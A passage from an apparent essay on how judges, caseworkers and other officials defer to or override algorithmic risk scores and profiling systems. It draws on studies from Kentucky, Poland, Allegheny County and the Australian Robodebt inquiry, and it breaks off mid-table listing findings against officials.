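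Kosuke Imai, James Greiner and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Unlike a before-and-after comparison, a randomised trial can separate the effect of a risk score from other changes happening at the same time. In roughly half of about 1,900 cases the judge received the Public Safety Assessment before setting bail, and in the rest the judge decided without it. Receiving the assessment made little difference overall to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. There were hints that judges who saw it were more lenient with women and stricter with men whom it rated as risky.

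In its latest analysis (Eli Ben-Michael et al., 2025), the same group found no significant improvement in the accuracy of decisions made with the tool. The group also estimated that following the recommendations alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge's, largely because it would have meant requiring cash bail from people who would have behaved well without it.

The Wisconsin study and the earlier one by Angelova and colleagues tested different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. They were testing how well the algorithm ranked defendants, so they compared it with judges who released the same share of people. The Wisconsin study tested the recommendations themselves, including where the designers had put the line between release and cash bail. A tool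 can rank defendants well and still recommend cash bail for too many of them. The studies also cover different courts and tools.

The Dane County judges may have read the assessment carefully and usually found that it matched their own judgment, so an average effect near zero doesn't show that they ignored it, either.

### What a recommendation changes

Albright argues that judges in Kentucky may ignore a risk score and still respond to advice about what to do with it. The argument depends on the consequences a judge faces for a mistake.

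Albright assumes that a judge compares two expected losses. If she demands money, the defendant may stay in jail because he can't pay, and she suffers some loss for having detained him. If she releases him without money, he may commit a crime, and she takes the blame. Suppose Troy has a 50% chance of being unable to pay and a 20% chance of committing a crime if released. Put the judge's loss from detaining him at 3 and the blame for a bad release at 10, in invented units. Demanding money then has an expected loss of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and releasing him has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2, so she demands money. Now suppose the law recommends release. If he commits a crime, she can point to the legislature, and the blame falls from 10 to 6. Releasing him now has an expected loss of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, so she lets him go, though her estimate of his risk hasn't changed.

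The 2011 law recommended against money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, who made up 90% of cases. Across about 131,000 first bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013, the share of these defendants whom judges released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%. The share barely changed for high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation.

Albright then compared defendants just above and below the line between moderate and high risk, such as Troy with and without a verified job. Before the law, those just below the line were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail, because "moderate" sounded better than "high" and because fewer of them had felony convictions. After the law, the gap was 12.7 points. The 6.2-point increase is the best estimate of the recommendation's effect.

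The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had never asked about, so the estimate needs a correction. Low-risk and moderate-risk defendants received the same recommendation, so any change at the line between those levels had to come from judges newly hearing the level. Albright uses this to calculate that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. Adjusting for the other 20% leaves an effect of between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Only 16% of defendants just over the line where the recommendation changed avoided money bail, so the effect equals the 30 to 40% increase that Albright reports.

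As a further check, Albright looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. A judge learns almost nothing from hearing that such a person is low risk, yet the share released without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

This is strong evidence that the recommendation itself changed decisions, but a sense of duty could explain the change as well as concern about blame could. The recommendation also made setting money bail slightly more work, because judges now had to give a reason. Two words such as "flight risk" were enough, but even that may matter on a call lasting a few minutes. Judges may also have concluded that they had been stricter about risk than the state was. The legislature recommended release for scores below 14, whereas matching existing practice would have meant recommending it only for scores below 4.

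Stevenson found that judges' first response faded, which is hard for the blame theory to explain, because the law stayed in force and a judge could still have pointed to it years later. Judges may have learned that it protected them less than they had hoped. It is at least as likely that some of the first response came from novelty and pressure from administrators.

Even when the response was strongest, judges still demanded money from about half of the people for whom the law advised against it. In slides on an earlier version of the research, Albright reports that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. Judges may have expected more blame if a Black defendant reoffended, or they may have thought him more dangerous than his score indicated. The recommendation gave judges the same protection whether the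 defendant was Black or white, so blame-shifting alone doesn't explain the difference.

Other evidence supports the theory. Judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues became harsher after police arrested another released defendant for a violent crime, although that arrest was irrelevant to the case in front of them. Departing from a score can also make blame worse. In 2021 the Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for his removal after a man out on low bail committed a deadly crime, and critics complained in part that the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

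### Scores as an explanation to the public

Between July 2022 and July 2023, Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts, 44% of those who handled pretrial hearings there, and watched about 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts. The judges brought up the risk score when it helped them and otherwise set it aside.

A judge whom Esthappan calls Hall acknowledged that when a victim wants the defendant locked up, Hall sometimes explains in court that the law and the score guide the decision. Judges in a southern county spoke of a "newspaper rule", which meant avoiding any decision that might appear in the next day's paper. Most hearings opened with a statement that a statistically validated assessment guided the judge's decisions. A judge who then decided against the score would say she was doing so "despite" it and give a moral reason. One judge detained a man with a low score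 because he had carried a gun with an extended magazine, which the tool did not take into account.

Interviews suit this question because they can reveal motives that court records can't. But judges may not know why they decide as they do, and confessions like Hall's are rare. Esthappan concludes that judges use scores mainly to justify punitive decisions, but the examples only partly support this, since Hall was defending a release. The study did not measure outcomes. Comparing hearing transcripts with scores could show whether judges cite high scores more often than low ones.

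Some of the judges also used the score simply to save time. One said it helped most when he had come into court in a hurry and had no time to read the file. He fits Lipsky's description of the overloaded official, and nothing in his remark suggests a wish to avoid blame.

### Why judges could refuse

Knes, Lowder and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-study examination of criminal-legal professionals' use of risk assessments in pretrial decision-making* that fewer studies have asked why judges don't regularly follow pretrial scores than whether the scores promote release without money bail. Job security does not seem to be the main reason. If it were, federal judges, who are appointed for life, should have been the most willing to depart from what they were given, but most of them applied a sentencing table that many disliked. Kentucky's district judges, who face election every four years,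 and Virginia's judges, who need the legislature to reappoint them, departed freely from risk scores.

Unlike most risk scores, the federal table was binding law until 2005, and prosecutors could appeal when a judge strayed from it. In *Risk Roulette*, a dissertation based on observed hearings and interviews with lawyers, Robson (2024) argues that earlier research looked at judges' attitudes and neglected the laws and procedures that shape what judges can do with a score. In Pennsylvania, the same judges generally followed the guidelines and ignored the score. The legal status of the two documents can explain this difference, which is hard to attribute to the judges' attitudes to statistics.

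Judges also control the last step. No program issues the bail order if they do nothing, and they don't need a supervisor's approval to make an exception. Ruth would have to ask her manager before giving Daniel his twelfth point, whereas a Kentucky judge only had to say a few words on the phone.

Monitoring probably matters, though the studies do not isolate its effect. Nobody used the Pennsylvania tool to check on judges, who could forget that it existed. Staff in Brayne and Christin's fieldwork feared surveillance and resisted more actively. So monitoring may produce resentment as well as obedience, and if an office counts overrides, staff could refuse openly less often and manipulate the inputs more. One could test this by sending a random half of judges a private monthly report of how often they depart from the score, then looking for changes in their decisions and in the data that officers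 enter.

Status helps judges to say that their own judgement is enough. Several judges in Pennsylvania thought a tool might be useful to less experienced colleagues. But status can't be essential to overriding a score, because Riley's pretrial officers, who had far less prestige, could also do it.

### The judges' motives

Of the six reasons an official might accept a system's result, protection from blame has the best support in the evidence from these courts. It fits the Kentucky figures, the harsher decisions after a violent crime makes the news, and what some judges told Esthappan, though none of these would be convincing alone. It is also hard to separate from the wish to keep one's job, as with the judges who followed detention recommendations before elections.

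A duty to obey the law, rather than the tool, also has some support. It would explain why Kentucky's judges responded more to a statute than to the same risk levels they had already been hearing for months, and why Pennsylvania's judges followed guidelines but not a suggestion on a form.

Judges' belief that the system decides better than they do is a smaller reason. Kentucky's judges used the risk levels in most cases while this was still optional, so they presumably found them informative. But both they and Virginia's judges lost interest over time, and people rarely lose interest in a tool they think is better than they are.

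The other two reasons hardly apply to judges. They did not need to give up the calculation to keep the work they valued, because nobody had taken that work away. Where they may have limited harm, as with young defendants in Virginia, they did so by departing from the score rather than by signing results they disagreed with. No court study has tested whether officials can protect people by signing such results.

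Most of these judges had real power over the outcome, and the tools they used were checklists and statistical scores, not the AI-drafted rulings that some judges now sign. Ruth can truthfully tell Daniel that the program decided, but when Hall tells a victim that the score guides him, he leaves out that he could have ignored it.

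## Caseworkers and profiling systems, 2002 to 2026

A judge who ignores a risk score still has to issue the order herself. But in many welfare offices, the program's result takes effect unless an official stops it, so doing nothing counts as agreeing. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how two Dutch agencies adopted this arrangement and then removed the official altogether.

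### From desk to screen to system

The officials who awarded Dutch student grants once had a lot of freedom. Most knew their applicants, and they sometimes phoned students to ask how they were getting on. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car might decide that the student could pay for his own education.

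Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. Automating the letters forced the office to standardise its types of decision, then the assessments behind them, and then the facts it collected. By the early 1980s, officers could do little except accept or reject what the computer proposed. In practice they "merely pressed a button", but they were still formally responsible for each grant.

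A 1986 law set out the assessment in detail, and the agency replaced these officers with clerks who typed in application forms. A person reviewed an application only if the student objected to the result. By 2002 students were increasingly entering their own data, so the clerks were disappearing too.

Bovens and Zouridis divide this history into three stages. In what Lipsky called a street-level bureaucracy, officials decide. In a screen-level bureaucracy, they decide through a computer that structures the case and often proposes the answer. In a system-level bureaucracy, the computer decides, and the remaining staff design the system, manage it, or deal with enquiries and objections. Dutch speeding fines went through similar stages. A police officer could once let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. After 1990, cameras and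 computers handled most cases, and the law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign.

These changes had advantages. A computer does not take into account whether an applicant came by car. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in similar agencies that found decisions were much more legally sound when expert systems fully supported them. They worried more about the designers, who have to turn vague legal terms into exact instructions. In one case, an administrative court rejected the student grants program's interpretation of the rules on travel expenses.

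The clerks who typed in forms were unhappy because automation had left them with something like a conveyor-belt job. Derber would have expected this of people who had lost control over how they did their work as well as over its goals. It is less clear what the officers who pressed the button in the early 1980s thought of their work. Bovens and Zouridis also don't report how often these officers rejected the computer's proposals, so the officers may have pressed the button because they agreed with the proposals.

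### The Polish profiles

In 2014 Poland introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. According to *Poland*, an article by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas for AlgorithmWatch, the system used 24 pieces of information about each person. Eight came from registration, including age, gender, disability and time out of work. A job centre clerk collected the rest in an interview at the computer. The questions sounded open, but the clerk had to match the replies to a list of options. There were 22 options for the main obstacle to returning to work. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on technology and rights, each entry scored between 0 and 8 points, and the total determined the profile.

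The first profile was for well-qualified people who would probably find work soon, and the second for people who needed more help and seemed likely to benefit from it. The third was for people with serious difficulties, such as chronic illness or addiction. *Profiling the unemployed* puts the three groups' shares at 2%, 65% and 33%. Job centres spent most of their resources on the second group and had little to offer the third. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* points out that people could not appeal against their profile. Anyone the system wrongly placed in the third group therefore depended heavily on the clerk.

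The clerk could accept or refuse the computer's result. Early statistics showed that clerks overrode it in just under 1 in 100 cases. According to AlgorithmWatch, they mostly lacked time to consider the result in detail, but also feared trouble from supervisors if somebody later questioned a change. This fear is the counterpart of the blame-sharing that Albright proposed for Kentucky's judges, since a clerk who overrode the computer would take the blame alone.

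Genuine agreement could explain some of the low figure. If a clerk sorted people at random, but in the same proportions as the system, she would match it in 0.02² + 0.65² + 0.33² of cases, or about 53%, because most people fall into the second group. But matching it in more than 99% of cases would require a level of agreement that independent assessors rarely reach. The job centres were also critical of the system. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of them called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted it changed.

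Clerks may also have thought an override pointless if their office had no money to help the person in any profile. Some probably influenced the result without overriding it. A clerk who has to choose among 22 obstacles can choose with a profile in mind, much as Ruth could have recorded "cannot cook". AlgorithmWatch reports that in many areas the computer's result was final, while in others it was only part of a wider assessment, and in some cases staff adjusted decisions to suit what the unemployed person expected. These offices all used the same program under the same law, so the differences must have had other causes, such as their managers, their workloads or the local labour market.

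Flaszyńska (2020) writes in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* ("profiling assistance for the unemployed") that profiling became a routine over time. Poland abolished it in June 2019, after the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the system could use. Mazur found in a case study that the algorithm differed from the law in ways that reflected political decisions. Polish politicians apparently kept much of the discretion that Bovens and Zouridis had expected to pass from officials to designers and legal staff.

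### Austria's second opinion

Austria's employment service, the AMS, planned a similar system that used past records to estimate each person's chance of finding work. People with at least a 66% chance of working for three months within the next seven went into the top group. Those with less than a 25% chance of working for six months within the next two years went into the bottom group, and everyone else went into the middle. As in Poland, the middle group was to receive the most expensive help.

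The AMS described the result as a second opinion and said its advisers would still make the final decision. They would sometimes have had good reason to overrule the result. In the published version of the model, being a woman lowered the estimate, and caring for a child or relative lowered it further, but only for women. An adviser who knew that a mother had reliable childcare could reasonably have moved her up a group.

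Doris Allhutter and colleagues (2020) doubted that advisers would remain so independent, because the AMS also wanted the system to make counselling more efficient, and accepting a result takes an adviser less time than disputing it. In August 2020, Austria's data protection authority blocked the planned launch, and the courts then considered how much the advisers would really have decided. The AMS may have been right about the advisers' independence, but neither their permission to override the system nor a count of overrides would have been enough to prove it.

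### What six overrides in a thousand could mean

Suppose two employment offices each report six overrides in 1,000 cases. Each adviser writes down her own choice of group before the program shows its result.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Adviser's first judgement differs from the program's | 8 | 200 |
| Adviser overrides the program | 6 | 6 |
| Adviser accepts a result that differs from her first judgement | 2 | 194 |
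| Share of disagreements that end in an override | 75% | 3% |

Both offices have an override rate of 0.6%. In Office A the advisers nearly always agree with the program and usually override it when they disagree. In Office B they disagree with it in a fifth of cases but almost always accept its answer. Without the advisers' first judgements, nobody could tell the two offices apart. Asking advisers afterwards would not help much, because people who have seen an answer tend to believe they would have reached it on their own.

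In the 194 cases in Office B, the advisers may have changed their minds because they learned something from the program, perhaps that people with a certain work history find jobs sooner than they had thought. The office could follow up these jobseekers to see whether the program's predictions were more accurate than the advisers' first judgements. If they were, the advisers had good reason to change their minds, though some may have done so only to avoid an argument.

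Writing down a judgement may also make an adviser more attached to it, so the exercise could reduce the deference it is meant to measure. The office could check for this by having a random half of its advisers work as usual and comparing the two groups' final decisions. For Ruth, the exercise would mean filling in one more box on the form before she saw Daniel's 11 points.

### Call workers who noticed errors

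In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault partly served as such a test. Workers on the county's child protection hotline decide whether a call about suspected abuse or neglect justifies an investigation. Since August 2016, they have usually seen a score from 1 to 20, which the county calculates from its records. The score estimates the risk that the county will later remove a child from home or receive another call about the child. If the estimated risk of removal is high enough, the program labels the call a "mandatory" investigation, but a worker can still close the call with a supervisor's approval.

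For some time, the program misread certain records as zero, so workers saw wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

The tool clearly influenced the workers. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the calls that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. But they still closed about a third of the calls that actually carried the label, even though this required a supervisor's approval, and investigated the other 66%. When the label was mistakenly applied, they investigated 57%.

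The workers were even better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. The investigators' findings suggest the workers were right. More than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

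In a later version of the study, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova were more cautious about the mistaken labels, since they counted only 41 such calls. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, workers seemed more likely to investigate these calls than similar ones without the label, and the investigations led to services less often. The numbers are too small to be sure, but the need for a supervisor's approval may have led workers to open some unnecessary investigations.

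The opposite error was far more common. By the later study's counts, the fault had hidden the label in more than two thirds of the calls that should have had it. Workers investigated these calls about as often as the ones where the label appeared. The comparison shows that they were relying on something besides the score. It doesn't prove that they recognised the errors, because the errors were not random, and families with scores that were too low may have sounded more worrying on the phone.

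The workers' judgement also affected racial differences in which calls were investigated. If the county had investigated only the highest-scoring calls, it would have investigated 66% of calls involving Black children and 51% of other calls. With workers deciding, it investigated 62% and 53%. This nine-point gap was about the same as before the county adopted the tool, so the workers kept the tool from widening the gap but did not reduce it.

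De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the workers did well, though the study could not test them. The workers could hear the caller, and they had access to the original records and time to look at them. Many had also learned to make these decisions before there was a score. This last explanation is worrying if correct, because workers who joined later would have had less practice in judging cases unaided, like the pension staff in Luhmann's example who could no longer do the calculations. The county could compare how often workers hired before and after August 2016 caught the errors.

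Anna Kawakami and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed workers in the same county and found that organisational pressures also affected how much the workers relied on the score. So these workers had some of the worries that Polish clerks described, though they disagreed with the computer far more often.

### Teams that decided before they looked

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in which child protection teams in Douglas County, Colorado, discussed 207 reports of possible maltreatment. As part of a randomised trial, some teams could see a risk score from 1 to 20 and others could not. Each team read the family's history and the new report, then discussed whether to investigate. Teams with access to the score opened it only after this discussion, and were supposed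 to take it into account. They spent about 12 minutes on an average case.

The teams talked before they looked at the score, so the transcripts contain much the same information as the first judgements in the employment office example. When the score matched their view, team members said it made sense and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned a score that supported the team's view.

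The teams found middling scores of little use. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". This was partly reasonable. A child scoring below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal from home within two years, and even a child scoring 20 had only a 35% chance. A team has to decide whether to investigate, and a score near the middle gives it little help.

When a score contradicted them, the workers usually explained why they thought it was wrong. Some said it gave too much weight to a family's past, so it would be too high for a family with many old reports and too low for one with none. Others thought particular facts, such as a parent's drinking, affected it too much. They also pointed to information the program had no access to, noting in four cases that the family already had a social worker or that the parents had already been referred to a counsellor.

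Some of these objections were sound. The program did not take the new report into account, so a child's fresh injury could not raise the score. But the workers also assumed that a parent's criminal record would raise it, when the program did not use those records. They had received three hours of training, and some admitted that they hadn't read the materials. Their explanations may therefore reflect their confidence in their own decisions more than the program's faults.

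Only two teams changed their decision after seeing a high score. One had planned to close a report of physical abuse in which the evidence about some cuts was unclear, but reconsidered after seeing a score of 16. The other had planned to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case, but contacted the colleagues handling that case after seeing a score of 20. Both teams became more cautious, which is consistent with both concern for the child and fear of blame. In another meeting, workers showed some fear of a superior, worrying that a supervisor might overturn their decision "because of the score".

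The study found no statistical link between scores and decisions, though with so few cases it could have missed a modest one. If the workers and the program had both been measuring danger to the child, one would expect some link even if nobody had looked at the score. They may have been measuring different things, since the program estimated how likely the child was to be removed from home within two years, while the team had to decide whether this report justified an investigation now.

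Eiermann and colleagues found no principled resistance to the tool. The workers ignored it or argued with particular scores, but unlike some of the court staff and police in Brayne and Christin's fieldwork, they did not treat it as a threat to their profession. They had less to resist, because the tool left the discussion and the decision with them. The study also covered only one county, early in the tool's use, and the workers knew they were on camera, so anyone who thought the whole project was wrong might not have said so.

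### Testing automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a system's output without checking it enough. It can lead a person to act on a false alarm or to miss a problem that the system has not flagged. Much of the early evidence came from aircraft cockpits, where a pilot can in principle find out whether an engine is on fire, while a caseworker has no comparable way to check a prediction that a child will come to harm next year.

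Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants imagined having to decide which of several teachers should not have their contract renewed. They saw a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other information. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

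In the first experiment, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow advice from the algorithm than advice from the expert. The second experiment, with 904 people, and the third, with 1,345 civil servants, produced the same result. These participants did not trust advice more when it came from a machine, though officials may still follow bad advice. The experiments also left out what the Polish clerks said they feared, since no participant had a supervisor who might later ask about an override.

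Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also looked for *selective adherence*, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to act on a poor prediction when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. They took part soon after a Dutch scandal over childcare benefits, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think had made them more alert to discrimination. Civil servants may also have differed from the public all along.

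Selective adherence would be hard to detect from an office's override figures. An official might follow the program in 95% of cases and still do harm if the other 5% were all people she liked. The Douglas County teams were selective in a milder way, examining how the program reached a result only when they disliked that result.

### Why some offices defer

Stefanie Behncke, Markus Frölich and Michael Lechner (2009) studied a Swiss experiment with a program that predicted which training or employment scheme would help each unemployed person most. Half of the advisers in the pilot offices, chosen at random, received the program's suggestions. They kept full discretion and largely ignored the suggestions. This result makes it doubtful that the Polish clerks deferred because job centre staff have less professional training or confidence than child protection workers.

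| Place | What the program does | What an official must do to depart from it | What officials did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | Sets a profile that stands unless the clerk refuses it | Refuse it on screen and perhaps answer to a supervisor later | Refused just under 1 in 100 |
| Allegheny County, calls with the mandatory label | Marks the call for investigation | Get a supervisor's approval | Closed about 1 in 3 |
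| Douglas County | Shows a score after the team has discussed the case | Keep to its own view | Nearly always kept to their own view |
| Swiss job centres | Suggests a scheme | Choose another scheme | Largely ignored the suggestions |

Officials deferred most where the program's result would stand if they did nothing. The program had much less influence where they had to decide themselves, especially where they had already discussed the decision. Four places are too few to prove a rule, and they differ in many other ways. A mistake in child protection can lead to a death, for instance, so workers may take more care than they would over a training voucher.

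*How context matters* (2025), a study of how Polish job centre staff oversaw the profiling system, argues that earlier research concentrated on the limits of human thinking. It adds four influences: policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology. This is a useful correction because the clerks' own reasons (lack of time and fear of supervisors) were mostly about the organisation.

Laboratory studies reviewed by Fogliato and colleagues suggest that time pressure can make people rely too much on a system. More time will help only if the official can use it to learn something, as the Allegheny workers could by opening the original records. It will do little for an official who already knows the result is wrong but is afraid to change it.

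Having to justify an override also discourages it, but evidence from Allegheny suggests the effect can be small. Workers there got a supervisor's approval to override a third of the labelled calls. Perhaps the supervisors approved readily, or the workers had better reasons. The Polish clerks did not need approval in advance, but they did not know who might question them afterwards or what answer would be good enough. Officials may find it easier to meet a definite requirement than an uncertain one.

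The effect of monitoring depends on what the supervisor checks. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000) had students do a flight simulation with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors than those who answered for something else or for nothing. The Polish clerks expected to answer for changing a profile but not for accepting a wrong one. If supervisors had also questioned a sample of accepted profiles, accepting would no longer have been the safe choice.

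Professional standing seems to matter less than one might expect. Eiermann and colleagues note that child protection workers tend to have short careers and a weak position compared with judges, yet the Douglas County teams trusted their own judgement. They may have drawn some confidence from deciding together by a familiar procedure, whereas a clerk working alone has no colleague to tell her that the computer must be wrong.

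An employment service could test some of these explanations by showing the program's result to a random half of its advisers before they choose a group and to the other half only afterwards, with the same supervisors and caseloads. If the advisers who saw the result afterwards deferred to it much less, fear of supervisors and lack of time could not be the whole explanation. Supervisors might still play a part, though, because an adviser who had already written down her reasons would have something to show them.

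## Who knew and who was blamed in two benefit scandals, 2013 to 2023

A count of overrides shows how often officials went along with a program, but seldom what they knew at the time. Public inquiries can find out more because they can demand emails and question witnesses under oath. Two inquiries examined benefit systems that had pursued people for money many of them did not owe. Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019. In the Netherlands, the tax authority's campaign against childcare benefit fraud became harsher from 2013 and ruined many families.

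### Dividing by 26

Robodebt was meant to find people on benefits who had under-reported their wages. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, but the program took the tax office's figure for the whole year, divided it by 26, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight (National Anti-Corruption Commission, *Operation Myrtleford*, 2026). If the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove that their reported earnings were right, and demanded repayment from anyone who could not.

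Suppose a shop worker named Mia earns $26,000 from July to December, loses her job, and claims a benefit from January to June. She truthfully reports that she earned nothing in those 13 fortnights. For simplicity, assume the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 in that fortnight.

| Each fortnight from January to June | What happened | What averaging assumes |
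|---|---|---|
| Mia's earnings | $0 | $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 |
| Benefit due to her | $500 | $500 − 0.5 × $900 = $50 |
| Overpayment | $0 | $450 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

Averaging would have been accurate if Mia had earned the same amount all year. But many people on benefits have irregular work, and the law required the department to assess what they earned in each fortnight.

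Mia would need payslips to clear herself, and the scheme went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the letters did not explain how a debt had arisen and sometimes gave no phone number.

Before Robodebt, compliance officers checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the person and, if that didn't resolve the matter, the employer. Robodebt removed most of that work. The scheme recovered more than $750 million from almost 400,000 people between 2016 and 2019, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026).

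### Warnings from officials

Catherine Holmes, a former judge, led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). The Department of Human Services paid benefits and designed the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law behind it.

Officials objected to robodebt before it existed. Macdonald (2023) lists many of their objections in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. In November 2014 David Mason, an acting director at Social Services, wrote that his department would not support the proposal because income averaging was not consistent with the law. In January 2015 his colleague Murray Kimber said that the proposal would need new legislation. Another manager, Andrew Whitecross, told Human Services that the proposal was probably unlawful and would be inaccurate. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at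 Social Services, also emailed her concerns that month.

Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, approved further work on the proposal in February, and a Cabinet committee adopted it in March. The paper the committee received omitted both averaging and the legal advice against it. Holmes found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, knew about both and was central to drafting the paper. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that he had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while the two departments were preparing it. Some of those who had objected may therefore have stopped because they thought the problem no longer existed.

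Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, saw in her own cases that staff had to ignore evidence that no debt existed. In early 2016 she reported this to her supervisor and an internal help desk. "We are being asked to commit a fraudulent act", she wrote. A year later, she emailed Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, because she feared that others were misleading Campbell about how much the work had changed. The scheme continued for almost three years after that email. The Canberra Times reports that Taylor and other public servants told the Royal Commission that nobody had taken their concerns seriously.

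Outside checks did not stop the scheme either. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated it in 2017, the Department of Social Services had the unfavourable legal advice from 2014 and a new, favourable opinion. Holmes later found that the new opinion was wrong and that the lawyer who wrote it had been under pressure. The department gave the Ombudsman both, but falsely said that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law.

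Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews officials' decisions, repeatedly ruled against averaging. But each ruling affected only the person who appealed, and the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. According to *Automated States* (Bednarz and Zalnieriute, 2023), such reviews corrected only 0.05% of the debts. In 2018 an outside law firm advised Social Services that averaging was unlawful, but the department left the advice in draft. The scheme ended in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General, the government's second-ranking legal officer, advised that an averaged figure alone could not establish a debt.

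### Ignorance, fear, loyalty and ambition

Inquiries can establish what people knew more easily than why they kept quiet. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme had so little direct evidence of what happened that it relied heavily on emails and briefing papers. Such records can prove that an official received legal advice, but an official who ignored the advice to get promoted is unlikely to have written that down.

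Some officials probably did not know the scheme was unlawful. Bernard Murphy, the judge who approved a class action settlement in 2021, called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration" whose faults should have been obvious to senior officials and ministers. But he thought a blunder was more likely than a conspiracy. Compliance officers had used averaging for years when they could not get better evidence, so it would have looked familiar. A later review by the Australian Public Service Commission found that some officials relied too heavily on assumptions and "entrenched legal views".

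Holmes saw documents that Murphy had not, and she reached a harsher conclusion. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), her preface described "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. People who had read the advice and then misdescribed it cannot claim ignorance as an excuse.

The clearest evidence of fear comes from junior staff. Johnson (2023) reports that front-line workers told the Royal Commission anonymously that they and their bosses had known the debt recovery was illegal. They withheld their names because they feared repercussions, even though the scheme had ended more than three years earlier. Anonymous accounts are hard to check, and these workers already knew the outcome when they wrote to the inquiry in 2023. Taylor's emails are better evidence of what a front-line officer could see,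 because she wrote them at the time. They also show that fear did not keep all staff silent.

Tenille Collins, an assistant director at Human Services, worried in 2014 that her department was putting the idea forward without testing it with policy staff or lawyers. Her director, Jason Ryman, shared her reservations but felt too pressed for time to delay.

Senior officials had closer ties to ministers. Holmes criticised how far public servants had gone to "oblige ministers on a quest for savings". She concluded that Campbell knew the Cabinet paper was misleading and stayed silent because Morrison wanted the proposal, which could not deliver the promised savings without averaging. Campbell denied deliberately misleading anyone.

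Officials may oblige a minister out of loyalty or ambition, and doing so usually serves both. Weber's official objects to an order but obeys if his superiors insist. Mason and Kimber objected in 2014 and 2015, but Cabinet could not insist on an unlawful scheme if nobody had told it that the scheme was unlawful. Officials who kept the advice out of the paper were therefore not obeying in Weber's sense, even if they thought they were being helpful. This counts against duty as an explanation but does not prove ambition, since people also hide bad news to avoid an unpleasant conversation. The Australian Public Service Commission noted that even experienced public servants could not or would not have difficult conversations while preserving their relationships with colleagues and ministers.

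Stuart Robert, the minister in charge of the scheme in 2019, told the Royal Commission that he had defended it in public despite private doubts, because Cabinet members must support Cabinet's decisions. Holmes accepted that he had to support the policy, but not that this allowed him to cite figures he knew could not be right. Weber thought the kind of loyalty Robert described was honourable in an official but not in a political leader.

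Wilson's conduct is the hardest to explain by a single motive. She raised concerns in January 2015, but in 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that she had intentionally misled the Ombudsman two years after raising them. By then the government had sent out large numbers of demands, and admitting the problem would have had far worse consequences for it than in 2015. That may be why she went on to protect a scheme she had objected to at the start, but the finding does not establish what she hoped to gain.

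The departments' lawyers were supposed to be more independent, but Holmes found that they did not "uniformly display a professional ethos" (Neilson, 2023, *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*). Leaving advice in draft suits both the lawyer, who has given a warning, and the client, who can say that the advice was never final. Holmes recommended that Social Services either finalise such advice within three months or record why it had not.

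### What happened to the Australian officials

Holmes referred several people to other bodies in a sealed chapter. The government released the chapter in March 2026, after all the resulting investigations had finished.

| Who | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell | Serious corrupt conduct in 2015 | No referral to prosecutors |
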